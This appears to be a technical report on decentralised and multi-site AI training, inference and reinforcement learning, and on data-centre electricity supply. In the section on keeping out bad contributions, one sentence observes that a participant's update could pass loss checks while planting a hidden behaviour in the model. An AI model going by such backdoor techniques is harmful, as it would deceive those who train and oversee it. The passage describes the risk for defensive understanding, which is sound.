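The FLOP figures below are 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens, a standard approximation. The last three rows are centrally trained models for comparison.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Who supplied the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10B | 1T | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | Up to 14 approved participants |
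| Consilience 40B | 40B | 1.2T | 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72B | 1.1T | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | At least 70 participants, up to 20 at a time |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6B | 0.5T | 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 330 contributed machines, plus the operator's |
| K2 | 65B | 1.4T | 5.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | One cluster |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 70B | 2T | 8.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Meta |
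| Marin | 535B (23B per token) | 18T planned | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | One organisation, with donated GPUs |

Prime Intellect, a start-up, released INTELLECT-1 in late 2024. On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, it scores level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a centrally trained model from about the same time that used a similar amount of computing. INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines to generate attempts for reinforcement learning on an existing 32-billion-parameter model. Prime Intellect then returned to a central cluster for the larger INTELLECT-3.

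Covenant-72B was a big improvement. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, compared with 32.7% for INTELLECT-1 and 24.2% for Consilience, which is no better than guessing. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, also compare it with K2 (65.5%) and LLaMA-2-70B (65.6%), but acknowledge that differences in training data make the comparison inexact. Covenant-72B did slightly worse than both on some other tests. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, calls Covenant-72B a model people would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024.

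Marin, an open model, is a fairer comparison for 2026. Training it takes about five times as much computing as Covenant-72B. A single organisation is running the training on GPUs donated by a foundation, and pre-training was due to finish on 1 December, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, describes the run as going "almost boringly well". Even Marin is small by commercial standards. The one-gigawatt site in the earlier estimate could do all of Covenant-72B's arithmetic in about 16 minutes.

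Communication doesn't seem to have slowed Covenant-72B's training much, though the published figures are hard to reconcile. Lidin and colleagues report that participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then exchanged updates for 70 seconds, over links of at most 500 megabits per second down and 110 up. But their compression settings imply about 2 GB per update, and downloading 19 updates at 500 megabits per second would take about 10 minutes. Perhaps the limits applied to each GPU. Even with 10-minute exchanges, the chips would have been busy two-thirds of the time.

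Pluralis-8B shows that many consumer machines can add up to little computing power. It trained at about 170,000 tokens per second, with 63% of the efficiency of H100s in a data centre. If Avraham and colleagues measured computing power at 16 bits, about 26 H100s in one room would have matched that speed. The model was only slightly worse than a centrally trained reference.

Some demonstrations have used larger models than Covenant-72B but trained them much less. Orion-100B has 100 billion parameters, but Macrocosmos stopped training after 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. That is about 7 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, roughly 1/700 of Covenant-72B's total. The company rented all 48 GPUs itself, in five US data centres, so the training was distributed but not decentralised. In *Bittensor This Week*, Victor reports a demonstration with 176 billion parameters on four machines.

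### How do projects keep out bad contributions?

Anyone with the right hardware could join Covenant-72B without approval. A program called a validator therefore checked the updates in each round, using a method called Gauntlet:

1. It runs quick checks on every participant, such as whether its copy of the model is in step with the shared one.
2. For some participants, it measures the model's loss on a little data before and after applying their update.
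3. It repeats this with data that the participant was supposed to train on and data that it wasn't. If the update helps more with the other data, the participant gets a negative score, since it may have copied someone else's work.
4. It combines these results with a ranking from earlier rounds and picks at most 20 updates.
5. The software rescales the chosen updates by their median size, so that one huge update can't dominate the average.

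On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates, and updates from 16.9 of them counted. Because of the surplus, a replacement was usually ready when someone left. These checks should catch useless or lazy work, but they protect less well against sabotage, because an update could lower the loss on ordinary text and still plant a hidden behaviour in the model.

Pluralis relied more on central control. A gatekeeper program checked each newcomer's software, and only Pluralis's own machines computed the averages, so an unreliable contributor couldn't spoil an averaging round. Contributors' machines also shut themselves down after failing two of their last three rounds. Avraham and colleagues say that the run was not decentralised in this respect.

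Another approach is to accept only finished improvements. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a 70-day competition in 2026 in which participants separately trained the current best model and submitted the result. A challenger replaced that model only if it had a clearly lower loss on text chosen after the submission. This approach needs little trust and no fast links, but it wastes a lot of work because most challengers fail. Only 203 of 2,163 won. The final model has 8.6 billion parameters and scored 75.3% on MMLU, well above Covenant-72B. However, the score is weak evidence of progress, because the model's documentation doesn't name the training datasets or indicate whether anyone checked them for test questions.

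Covenant-72B and Teutonic-I both paid participants through Bittensor, a blockchain network with its own currency, TAO. The payments encourage people to contribute chips, but they also expose projects to disputes within the network and falls in TAO's price. Covenant AI, the developer of Covenant-72B, left the network a month after announcing the model. It accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the network and taking "punitive actions", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026). The company said he had suspended its payments from the network. Steeves replied that he has no power to do so, as reported in The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). The price of TAO fell 15% amid the dispute, which reduced the value of what participants earned.

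### Could decentralised runs catch up with the frontier?

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold per year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years.

Epoch AI considers this technically feasible. It estimates that sending only a quarter of the values in each update, at 4 bits each, would allow a training run 64 times as large as INTELLECT-1, and that exchanging updates while training continues would allow a further fourfold increase. The resulting run would use about 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, less than a thirtieth of the computing used for Grok 4. Closing that gap would require methods that nobody has combined at scale. By a rough extrapolation, a run with 10,000 participants would also need six times as much computing as a centralised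 one to produce an equally good model.

Epoch AI mainly doubts that decentralised training networks can get enough chips. Frontier companies have little reason to join them because they can build more efficient data centres of their own. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, peaked at 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, which would give about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin's infrastructure is worth about $30 billion, enough to build a gigawatt AI site, but Bitcoin pays its miners, and an AI project would need a similar flow of money. Epoch AI concluded that the networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold but would probably not catch up with frontier companies this decade.

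Results since then support the doubt more than the trend. Twenty-fold growth from Consilience would produce a run of about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by late 2026. Covenant-72B, which was already in progress when the review came out, reached less than a tenth of that, and no later run of known size came close to it. Its training also took longer than planned because too few participants joined. Meanwhile, the largest data centre grew almost fivefold, from about 300,000 H100e to nearly 1.5 million. One year is too short to reject a trend that goes back to 2020, but the gap has probably widened.

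The gap in speed may also have been larger than Epoch AI thought. It estimated that Covenant AI's network ran at 9 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. The batch sizes and round times that Lidin and colleagues give imply an average of about 7 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, more than 4,000 times slower than a frontier data centre.

BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described a plan to train a trillion-parameter model on the part of Bittensor that had hosted Covenant-72B. The next model from that part of the network was Teutonic-I. A successor would have 110 billion parameters, but the checkpoint described in greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* contains only random weights.

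### Training across public supercomputers

Academic researchers have a similar problem because they get computing time in small pieces from separate institutions. In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026) used DiLoCo to train a model with 0.6 billion parameters across three supercomputers up to 7,400 km apart: Snellius in the Netherlands, LUMI in Finland and Frontier in Tennessee.

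The system worked, but the model was clearly worse. Trained across three sites, it reached a perplexity of 34.7, compared with 28.2 for a run on Snellius alone with the same number of steps and tokens. A version with two sites reached 37.5 and took almost 20 hours, while the Snellius run took less than 6. The three-site model's loss was about 0.21 higher than the Snellius run's. That gap is similar to the one in the nanochat test, which also used a small model and exchanged updates every 100 steps. That interval may be too long for models of this size.

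Much of the work went into differences between the sites:

| | Snellius | LUMI | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Nvidia H100 | AMD MI250X | AMD MI250X |
| Programming software | CUDA | ROCm | ROCm |
| Outgoing connections | Direct | Through address translation | Through a web proxy |
| Longest job allowed | 120 hours | 48 hours | 24 hours |

Frontier's proxy cut off long-lived connections, so the team had to exchange weights through short web requests. Each supercomputer also has its own queue, and no site can start a job on demand. The team wrote a planner that gets a likely start time from each queue and begins with whichever site is free. In an idealised projection, this cut the total time by 18–43% compared with waiting for all the sites.

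Sites could leave at any time, so a coordinator leased small blocks of text to each site instead of dividing the data in advance. It took blocks back if a site stopped sending signals. Sites dropped out four times in a run of almost 24 hours. The coordinator recovered 25 of 2,070 leased blocks, and no block was lost or used twice. Frontier processed 5.5 times as much data as Snellius, so equal shares would have left Snellius far behind.

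Public machines can train much larger models than this. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes pre-training a model with about a trillion parameters on shared European infrastructure.

### Moving the weights instead of the data

US national laboratories have another reason to train together, since some of their data is classified or otherwise restricted and can't leave the site. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Sandia, Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos laboratories each train a copy of the model on their own data and send only the weights to a central server, which combines them. The laboratories first tested this on public scientific papers, with Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters. They have since used it on classified machines to train models on proprietary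 data.

In a separate project, four Department of Energy supercomputers with more than 1,700 GPUs from three manufacturers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on chemistry tasks. Each site had different tasks, and the combined model had a lower test loss than any site's own model. All four sites had reserved machines for the same period. In a smaller test without reservations, waiting in queues could take up most of the time.

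Memory was the first obstacle. One copy of the 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 130 GB, which strained the shared login computers where the software combined the weights. The teams solved this by compressing the weights and streaming them from files. Kotevska and colleagues say that exchanging full weights would become impractical at a trillion parameters.

Keeping the data in place doesn't make it completely safe, because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training data from a model's updates. Adding random noise reduces this risk but can make the model less accurate, and nobody has yet validated improved versions of the technique on large deployed systems. Each site must also decide whether to run other people's code on its sensitive data. Kotevska and colleagues recommend that trusted reviewers sign the software, so that sites don't each have to repeat the same security review.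 They found that joint projects most often fail over coordination, including contracts, approvals and the incentives of the people who control the data.

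## How are inference and reinforcement learning spread across sites?

Developers spread inference by putting complete copies of a model at many sites and sending each request to one of them. In reinforcement learning, copies at many sites can generate attempts while one cluster updates the model and sends out new weights. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trained a trillion-parameter model this way, generating attempts in the United States and Europe, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Inference and reinforcement learning usually need much less traffic between sites than pre-training. Splitting a single request between sites is harder, because the intermediate results for a long prompt can take up tens of gigabytes.

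### Prefill, decode and the key-value cache

During inference, a model first reads the whole prompt at once (prefill), then writes the answer one token at a time (decode). Prefill speed depends mainly on how fast the chips can do arithmetic, and decode speed on how fast they can read their memory. Operators therefore often run the two phases on separate machines, which *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026) calls the industry standard.

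Prefill and decode share a key-value cache. For every token, each attention layer (a part of the model that relates tokens to each other) computes lists of numbers called keys and values. The model reuses them for every later token, so it stores them in the cache instead of recomputing them. If prefill and decode run on different machines, the cache has to be sent between them.

Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-235B has 94 layers, and each stores keys and values for 4 attention heads with 128 numbers per head. At 2 bytes per number, one token takes up

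2 × 94 × 4 × 128 × 2 bytes = 192,512 bytes

A prompt of 131,072 tokens, about as long as a novel, therefore produces a cache of 25.2 GB. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), a paper from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, reports that a machine with eight H200 GPUs produces this model's cache at 21.5 gigabits per second for prompts of this length. That implies a prefill time of 9.4 seconds. The table compares Qwen3 with an internal Moonshot model.

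| Model | Cache | Prefill time | Transfer at 100 Gbit/s | Transfer at 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 25.2 GB | 9.4 s | 2.0 s | 20 s |
| Moonshot's 1-trillion-parameter model | 2.4 GB | 7.4 s | 0.2 s | 1.9 s |

Moonshot's model is over four times as large, but its cache is a tenth of the size. Three-quarters of its layers use a form of attention that stores a fixed amount of data however long the prompt is.

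### When can the two phases run at different sites?

Prefill and decode can run at different sites if the link can carry caches as fast as the prefill machines produce them. Mooncake, Moonshot's serving system, sends each layer's cache while later layers are still being computed, according to *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026). If the link keeps up, the transfer adds little to the user's wait. Distance matters much less than bandwidth because the signal's travel time adds only milliseconds, once per request.

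A 10 Gbit/s link can't keep up with even one machine running Qwen3 on these long prompts. A 100 Gbit/s link can serve four such machines, or 38 running Moonshot's model. Running Qwen3 on 512 H200s with prompts of about 32,000 tokens would need 2.1 terabits per second. That is too much for an ordinary rented link but only about 0.5% of the capacity Microsoft has stated for its AI WAN. A company with its own long-distance fibre therefore has more freedom to spread inference across sites than one without.

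*Prefill-as-a-Service* estimates how much could be gained by separating prefill from decode. It considers 32 H200s in one cluster and 64 H20s in another, with about 100 Gbit/s between them. The H20 is much slower at arithmetic than the H200, so it suits decode better than prefill.

| Arrangement | Requests per second | Wait for the first token (90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| 96 H20s in one cluster | 2.11 | 9.7 s |
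| All prefill on H200s, all decode on H20s | 2.45 | 3.5 s |
| Only long prompts go to the H200s | 3.24 | 3.5 s |

The last arrangement sends prompts of more than about 19,400 tokens, which make up half of the total, to the H200s. It handles 54% more requests than the 96 H20s but uses only 13 Gbit/s of the link. But much of the gain comes from better chips, and at equal cost the gain shrinks to about 15%. The researchers calculated these results from measured prefill and decode speeds, assuming a steady flow of requests, so the results are weaker evidence than a test with real users.

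Long conversations complicate the choice, because every new message needs the cache from earlier turns. The decode machines can process a short follow-up message themselves, which avoids another transfer. Compressing the cache also makes transfers faster. *AnchorKV* (2026) reports shrinking it about 20-fold with little or no loss of decoding speed, though prefill took 12–30% longer. At that ratio, Qwen3's 25.2 GB cache would take about 1 second to send at 10 Gbit/s. The tests used models with at most 24 billion parameters.

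### Copying a model or splitting it

If each site has a complete copy of the model, only the prompt and the answer (usually a few kilobytes of text) need to cross between sites. Running prefill and decode at different sites also requires a complete copy at each site, but the cache has to cross as well.

Splitting the model itself between sites is much slower, because each token has to pass through every layer before the next one can start. Suppose the first half of the layers is in Chicago and the second half is in Ashburn, with the 21-millisecond round trip from Nvidia's training test. A model that normally writes 40 tokens per second spends 25 milliseconds on each, so the extra 21 milliseconds would cut its speed to about 22 tokens per second. The operator could serve other users during the network delay, but each user would still wait longer.

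There is rarely a reason to split one copy of a model across sites for inference. Moonshot runs its trillion-parameter model on eight GPUs, so even a small site can hold many copies.

### How does a request reach a site?

The nearest site usually gives the fastest first token, but it may be full. Sending a request to another region can add up to 200 milliseconds. That would be too slow for ordinary web pages, which often take only tens of milliseconds to process, but it matters less for a language model, which may need several seconds to answer. *SkyLB* (Xia, Mao and colleagues, 2025) therefore shares machines among regions whose busy hours differ.

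In this system, a request first goes to a router in the nearest region, which sends it to a local machine if one can start immediately. Otherwise, the router forwards the request to the region with free capacity whose caches match the largest share of the prompt, and a router there picks the machine. Cache matching saves work because a machine that has already processed the start of a conversation can skip that part of prefill.

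In a set of real chatbot conversations from five regions, traffic in the busiest hour was between 2.9 and 33 times that in the quietest, depending on the region. For all five regions combined, the ratio was only 1.29. Xia and colleagues calculate that buying enough machines for the combined peak would cost 40.5% less than buying enough for each region's own peak.

Their test showed a smaller saving. Nine machines shared among the United States, Europe and Asia handled as much traffic as twelve that served only their own regions, a 25% reduction. With equal numbers of machines, sharing raised throughput by 7–18%. Throughput was 1.43 to 2.06 times as high as with Google's general-purpose gateway for several clusters, partly because the router found reusable caches more often. The test used an 8-billion-parameter model on one small GPU per machine, and simulated a busy period in the United States.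 Larger models have larger caches, so sending their conversations to another region could add more overhead.

An operator could also move requests to a site where power is cheap or plentiful, or away from a site that has agreed to use less power at peak times. Xia and colleagues' router doesn't take power into account, so their savings come only from using fewer machines.

Rules on where data may be processed can exclude sites that would otherwise be best. According to *HACO* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock service can route requests between regions either within a chosen geography or across Amazon's commercial regions worldwide. A customer that has to keep data in Europe would need the first option, so it could not use idle machines in America during Europe's busiest hours.

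### What has to cross between sites in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning needs machines to generate attempts (often called rollouts), a training cluster to update the model, and ordinary processors to run the code or tools that the model uses. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that generating attempts takes more than 70% of the time, and *TensorHub* (2026) reports over 90% in some cases.

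The attempts are small enough to send easily. The new weights are the main burden, because every copy of the model that generates attempts needs them after each update. At 2 bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes. Jiang and colleagues estimate that sending a model of this size between two Amazon cloud regions takes 87.5 minutes.

Only about 1–2% of the stored values change in each step, because the generating copies usually store weights as 16-bit numbers, which can't represent very small changes. Near 0.01, for example, neighbouring values in the usual 16-bit format are about 0.00006 apart. Reinforcement learning often uses a learning rate of 0.000001, and AdamW typically moves a weight by about that much or less per step. It would take about 60 such steps in the same direction to reach the next value, so at most about one weight in 60 changes at each step.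 The training cluster keeps more precise copies, so the small changes still add up. Pre-training uses learning rates around 100 times higher, so sending only the changed values saves much less there.

Jiang and colleagues send only the changed values, and the receiving copies end up identical to the original. For a trillion-parameter model, this takes 150 to 300 seconds, even if 3% or 5% of the values change. For a model with 235 billion parameters and real updates, it took 28.5 seconds, compared with 209 seconds for *AReaL-DTE* (2026), another method that sends only changes, and 47 minutes for a system that sends every weight. Finding the changes also takes time, so sending every weight is faster on fast links (above about 200 Gbit/s with 32 training GPUs).

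Cursor's training job shows that this works in production. It used GPUs in three regions and ordinary processors in four. After each step, the training cluster uploaded the weight changes, compressed to a few gigabytes, to shared cloud storage. Inference clusters in the United States and Europe downloaded them from there, so they needed no direct connection to the training cluster. Some inference and tool-running services failed during the run, but training continued.

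A company can also generate attempts on machines that normally serve users. *ROSE* (2026) does this with spare GPU time, while giving users' requests priority. A site that gets few requests at night could therefore contribute to training until demand returns in the morning.

### How old can the generating copies be?

In synchronous reinforcement learning, the copies of the model that generate attempts wait for new weights before starting the next batch. In asynchronous systems, they continue with older weights while the training cluster computes an update. This keeps more chips busy, but the model then learns from attempts made by an earlier version, which can make the updates less accurate.

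A lag of one step can be enough to hide the time it takes to send new weights. Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *AuroraRL*, give the example of an 8-billion-parameter model that spends 45 seconds generating attempts. Sending all its weights takes 128 seconds at 1 Gbit/s, but their method sends 79 times less data, which would take under 2 seconds. They tested models with 4 to 14 billion parameters in up to four regions on three continents. Training was at most 8.91% slower than in an ideal single data centre with fast links, and they report no loss of accuracy.

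Larger lags are also common. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) cites a recommendation of up to eight steps. In its tests, more than 98% of the weights stayed the same over eight steps, so a site that missed several updates could catch up with a small download.

Reflection AI set no strict limit on how far the weights generating attempts could lag behind the newest ones when it trained Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the weights could change several times during one long attempt. The model finished its current turn using a cache from the old weights, then reread the conversation with the new weights at the start of the next turn. The company controlled the lag by limiting how many attempts could start. The largest part of the lag arose because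 some attempts at the same task progressed faster than others, and so used different versions of the model. This suggests that a few extra seconds of transfer between sites would have made little difference.

Reflection AI reports that Beam kept improving as it received more reinforcement learning, and Cursor's model also improved greatly over the one it started from. But neither company compares its run with a synchronous one of the same size, so it isn't clear how much the lag reduced quality. In a narrower test by Jiang and colleagues, sending only the changes to the weights gave the same average reward over 50 asynchronous steps as sending all the weights, even though the team repeatedly shut down some of the generating machines.

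### How did Reflection AI divide its chips?

The table gives a rough estimate of how much GPU time each part of Beam's training took, based on Reflection AI's figures. It assumes that the reinforcement learning run lasted 28 days at its largest reported size.

| Work | GPUs | Days | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6,144 | 21.9 | 135,000 |
| Reinforcement learning: generating attempts | 8,576 | 28 | 240,000 |
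| Reinforcement learning: updating the model | 1,920 | 28 | 54,000 |

Reinforcement learning took about 2.2 times as much GPU time as pre-training, and generating attempts alone took more than half of the total. The shares would probably differ if measured in operations, because chips do fewer operations per second during decode than during pre-training. The estimate covers one model's training and leaves out the shorter stage between pre-training and reinforcement learning, failed experiments and inference for customers. It therefore doesn't show how Reflection AI or any larger developer divides all its computing power.

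Beam's training may have been less spread out than Cursor's. Reflection AI ran the model's tools in more than 20 clusters across four cloud regions, but it doesn't say that the GPUs were in different regions. The generating machines fetched new weights directly from the training machines' memory or from each other.

### Do these workloads reduce the need for one giant site?

Spreading inference and reinforcement learning across sites reduces how many chips have to be in one place, but pre-training still sets a high minimum. Reinforcement learning for Reflection AI's Beam used about 10,500 GPUs at its peak, of which only 1,920 had to work together closely to update the model. To keep its main site as small as possible, Reflection AI could have generated the model's attempts at tasks elsewhere. It would still have needed 6,144 GPUs in one place for pre-training, about 59% of the reinforcement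 learning peak, unless it split pre-training between sites too.

The saving would be larger for a developer that spends a greater share of its computing on inference or reinforcement learning. It would shrink or disappear if pre-training grew just as fast. Microsoft says large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single facility.

Developers should still be able to spread reinforcement learning across sites when models are much larger. In Jiang and colleagues' test with a 120-billion-parameter model, the compressed changes were 2.4% of the model's size. At the same ratio, an update for Epoch AI's hypothetical 72-trillion-parameter model would be about 3.5 terabytes, which a 1-terabit-per-second link could carry in 28 seconds. The generating sites would need more chips for each copy of the model, but still far fewer than a gigawatt campus has.

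A developer may still prefer one giant site because the same chips can switch between pre-training, generating attempts for reinforcement learning, and serving users. Spreading inference and reinforcement learning across sites is therefore most useful to developers that can't get enough power or chips in one place, or that already have idle machines elsewhere.

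## Where does the power come from, and does using several sites make it easier to find?

Most AI data centres use the public grid or want to, and some burn natural gas on site while they wait for a connection. Splitting a cluster across several sites makes power easier to find when the obstacle is a local power line or substation. It helps much less when a whole region is short of power plants, because total demand stays the same. A developer can avoid that problem by choosing sites in different regions, or reduce it by agreeing to use less power for a few hours a year.

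### How much electricity do data centres use?

Data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 GW, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026). That was about 1.7% of world consumption, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* puts at 28,600 TWh. Data centre consumption grew by 17% in 2025, and consumption by AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. Spencer and Singh expect the total for all data centres to reach 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of world demand.

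Forecasts of data centre electricity use in the United States differ widely. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, estimate that data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. Their central projection for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8%. EPRI, a research institute that serves the electricity industry, raised its range for 2030 by 60% in *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026).

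| Forecast for US data centres in 2030 | Electricity use |
|---|---|
| IEA, early 2025 | About 430 TWh |
| EPRI, 2026 | 390–800 TWh |
| Smith and colleagues, central case | 649 TWh |
| Smith and colleagues, full range | 521–843 TWh |

Much of the disagreement is about chips. Smith and colleagues, like the IEA, start from the number of servers that manufacturers ship, then estimate how much power each one uses. Shipments are hard to predict. One market-research firm recently cut its forecast of AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half but raised its revenue forecast, because it now expects fewer, more powerful chips.

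How heavily the chips are used matters even more in the Berkeley model. If servers used for inference were 30% busy instead of 20%, and drew 30% of their rated power when idle instead of 20%, the 2030 total would be 20.6% higher. If AI chips lasted four years instead of five, the total would be 9.1% lower.

The Berkeley projection may be too high for two reasons. It treats all custom AI chips, such as Google's TPUs, as if they were in the United States, because nobody has data on how many go abroad. It also leaves out possible shortages of grid power, so it is closer to what the chips would use if they could all be connected. The IEA lowers its projection to account for such bottlenecks. The two projections can't easily both be right, since 649 TWh in the United States would leave only about 300 TWh of the IEA's world total for the rest of the world. Other countries already used more than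 200 TWh in 2024, and REGlobal's *Energy for AI*, which reproduces the IEA's 2025 analysis, projects that China alone will add about 175 TWh by 2030.

Grid planners also have to consider peak demand. An annual total of 649 TWh is an average of 74 GW, but Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres use only about half of their connection capacity, mainly because of backup equipment and maintenance. On that assumption, US data centres would need 148 GW of connections in 2030, an increase of 17.4 GW a year from 2024.

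### From application to connection

A large site usually goes through four stages before it can draw power from the grid:

1. The developer applies to the local utility, stating the location, the maximum power and the date it wants to start.
2. Engineers study whether the existing lines, transformers and power plants could serve the site on the busiest days, even after a major line or plant fails.
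3. The utility lists the upgrades it needs, and the developer signs a contract and puts up money for some or all of them.
4. The utility gets permits, orders equipment and builds the upgrades, then connects the site, often in steps.

A data centre can be running two to three years after the developer decides to build it, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. But Spencer and Singh report waits of five to ten years for a grid connection in many places, and two to three years for a new transformer. In the United States, connection requests for at least 200 MW take more than 55 months, according to Epoch AI.

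Some of the delay comes from projects that will never be built. Developers can apply in several places and build in only one, so engineers study sites that later drop out and may then have to redo the calculations for those that remain. Faster studies would help, but they wouldn't shorten the wait for transformers and power lines.

### Would ten small sites connect sooner than one large one?

Suppose a developer wants 3 GW, either on one campus or on ten sites of 300 MW each. The smaller sites put much less strain on existing lines. According to Epoch AI, the strongest power corridors in the United States, which have two circuits at 765 kilovolts, carry 6 to 7 GW over long distances. The large campus would need almost half of that capacity, and each small site about 5%.

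Smaller sites are also less financially risky for utilities. If an AI company goes bankrupt or needs less power than it expected, the utility can find a new customer for 300 MW more easily than for 3 GW. And the developer can start work at the first site while the others are still waiting.

A 300 MW request is still above 200 MW, the level above which waits exceed 55 months. To stay below it, the developer would need at least sixteen sites. Ten applications also require ten sets of studies, and the cluster reaches full size only when the slowest is complete.

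A bigger problem with using the spare capacity of existing power plants, as Epoch AI's 23-site example does, is that it may not be available when local demand peaks. The largest amount Epoch AI found at one plant was about 800 MW, at Rock Springs in Maryland. That plant generates only 2% of what it could in a year because it runs only during those peaks. A data centre next door could use the plant for most of the year but would have to cut back when the grid needed it, unless someone built a replacement. The plan therefore depends on data centres being able to reduce their power use, as well as on small sites.

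Splitting a cluster within one region doesn't fix a regional shortage either. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states between Illinois and New Jersey and in Washington, D.C., holds auctions to secure enough power plants for future peaks. Its auction for 2028/29 fell 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026). Ten 300 MW sites in PJM's area would add as much to that shortage as one 3 GW site.

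Fibre between sites costs little compared with the buildings. At Epoch AI's figures of $53,000 per kilometre for digging and $6,700 for the cable, connecting a site 300 km away costs about $18 million, while the building for a 300 MW site costs about $3.6 billion. The need for separate permits and staff at every site is a bigger obstacle than the fibre. Developers don't seem to be moving to very remote places to find power. Of 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States, 19 are within 65 km of a city with at least 100,000 people, according to Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, an IEA presentation. The need for workers is probably one reason. But EPRI sees new capacity appearing outside the established data-centre states, which suggests that developers now give more weight to power and land, especially for training.

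### Gas, batteries, reactors and new lines

For the most expensive AI sites, getting electricity quickly usually matters more than its price. Spencer and Singh put the cost of an advanced AI data centre, including its chips, at $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt. If electricity cost $120 per megawatt-hour instead of $60, a site using a constant gigawatt would pay about $0.5 billion more per year, far less than it would lose by leaving its chips idle for a year.

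| Source | Speed | Cost | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site gas | Up to about 5 years for new turbines, less for turbines already in stock | 1.3 to 1.7 GW of equipment for each GW of demand | 3 to 4 million tonnes a year per GW |
| Batteries | Usually quick to install | Rises with each hour of storage | Depends on the power that charges them |
| Existing nuclear plants | Quick once both sides sign | Negotiated price | Almost none |
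| Small new reactors | About 2030 at the earliest | Uncertain until the first ones run | Almost none |
| New transmission lines | Often 4 to 8 years in rich countries | Depends on length and terrain | Depends on the plants at the other end |

The emissions figure for gas assumes 0.35 to 0.5 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. Gas needs so much spare equipment because turbines break down and need maintenance. On the grid, hundreds of plants back each other up, but an isolated site has to provide its own backup.

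Kauf counts 47 GW of proposed on-site gas projects for US data centres, but satellite images show that only about a fifth of the projects have begun clearing land or building. Spencer and Singh expect on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 GW of data centres worldwide by 2030. Turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025, so a developer ordering now may wait as long for a turbine as for a grid connection.

A developer that already has turbines can get power quickly, as SpaceX did for its Memphis campuses. The company installed gas turbines in nearby Mississippi for Colossus 1 and 2. Voltgrid News reports that a Reuters investigation found it lacked federal air permits for more than 50 of them. By 2025, Colossus 1 was drawing grid power during off-peak hours and using its own generators at peak times, according to Epoch AI.

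SpaceX may use turbines again at Colossus 3, its proposed 6 GW campus in Arizona. Radio station KJZZ reported that they would run until the regional electricity cooperative could supply the full amount, but SpaceX hasn't confirmed this. Powering the whole campus with gas would require a large pipeline and roughly 8 to 10 GW of equipment, about a fifth of Kauf's national total. The need for a large pipeline is a reason to spread on-site gas over several campuses, since an existing pipeline is more likely to have room for a few hundred megawatts than for several gigawatts. When Epoch AI looked in 2025, it knew of no AI data centre with plans for more than a gigawatt of off-grid power.

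Batteries can supply a site during short peaks, though they don't generate electricity. A battery that replaces 300 MW for four hours must store 1,200 MWh. Spencer and Singh expect data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030, many of them to smooth the rapid swings in AI chips' power use, which also cause problems for the grid.

A deal with an existing nuclear plant gives a data centre low-carbon power soon, but adds none to the grid, so other customers may have to rely more on gas. Deals for small modular reactors would add supply. Data-centre companies' conditional agreements for these reactors grew from about 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW a year later, but Spencer and Singh don't expect the first projects to start running until around 2030.

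Technology companies sign about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable power. Data-centre companies' contracts would cover almost half the sector's electricity consumption over a year. But they don't guarantee wind or solar power in every hour, so data centres still need the grid or storage on a windless night. EPRI expects gas to provide most of the additional US supply under current policies. It expects low-carbon sources to provide a larger share if companies keep their climate commitments.

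### Can an AI cluster cut back when the grid is full?

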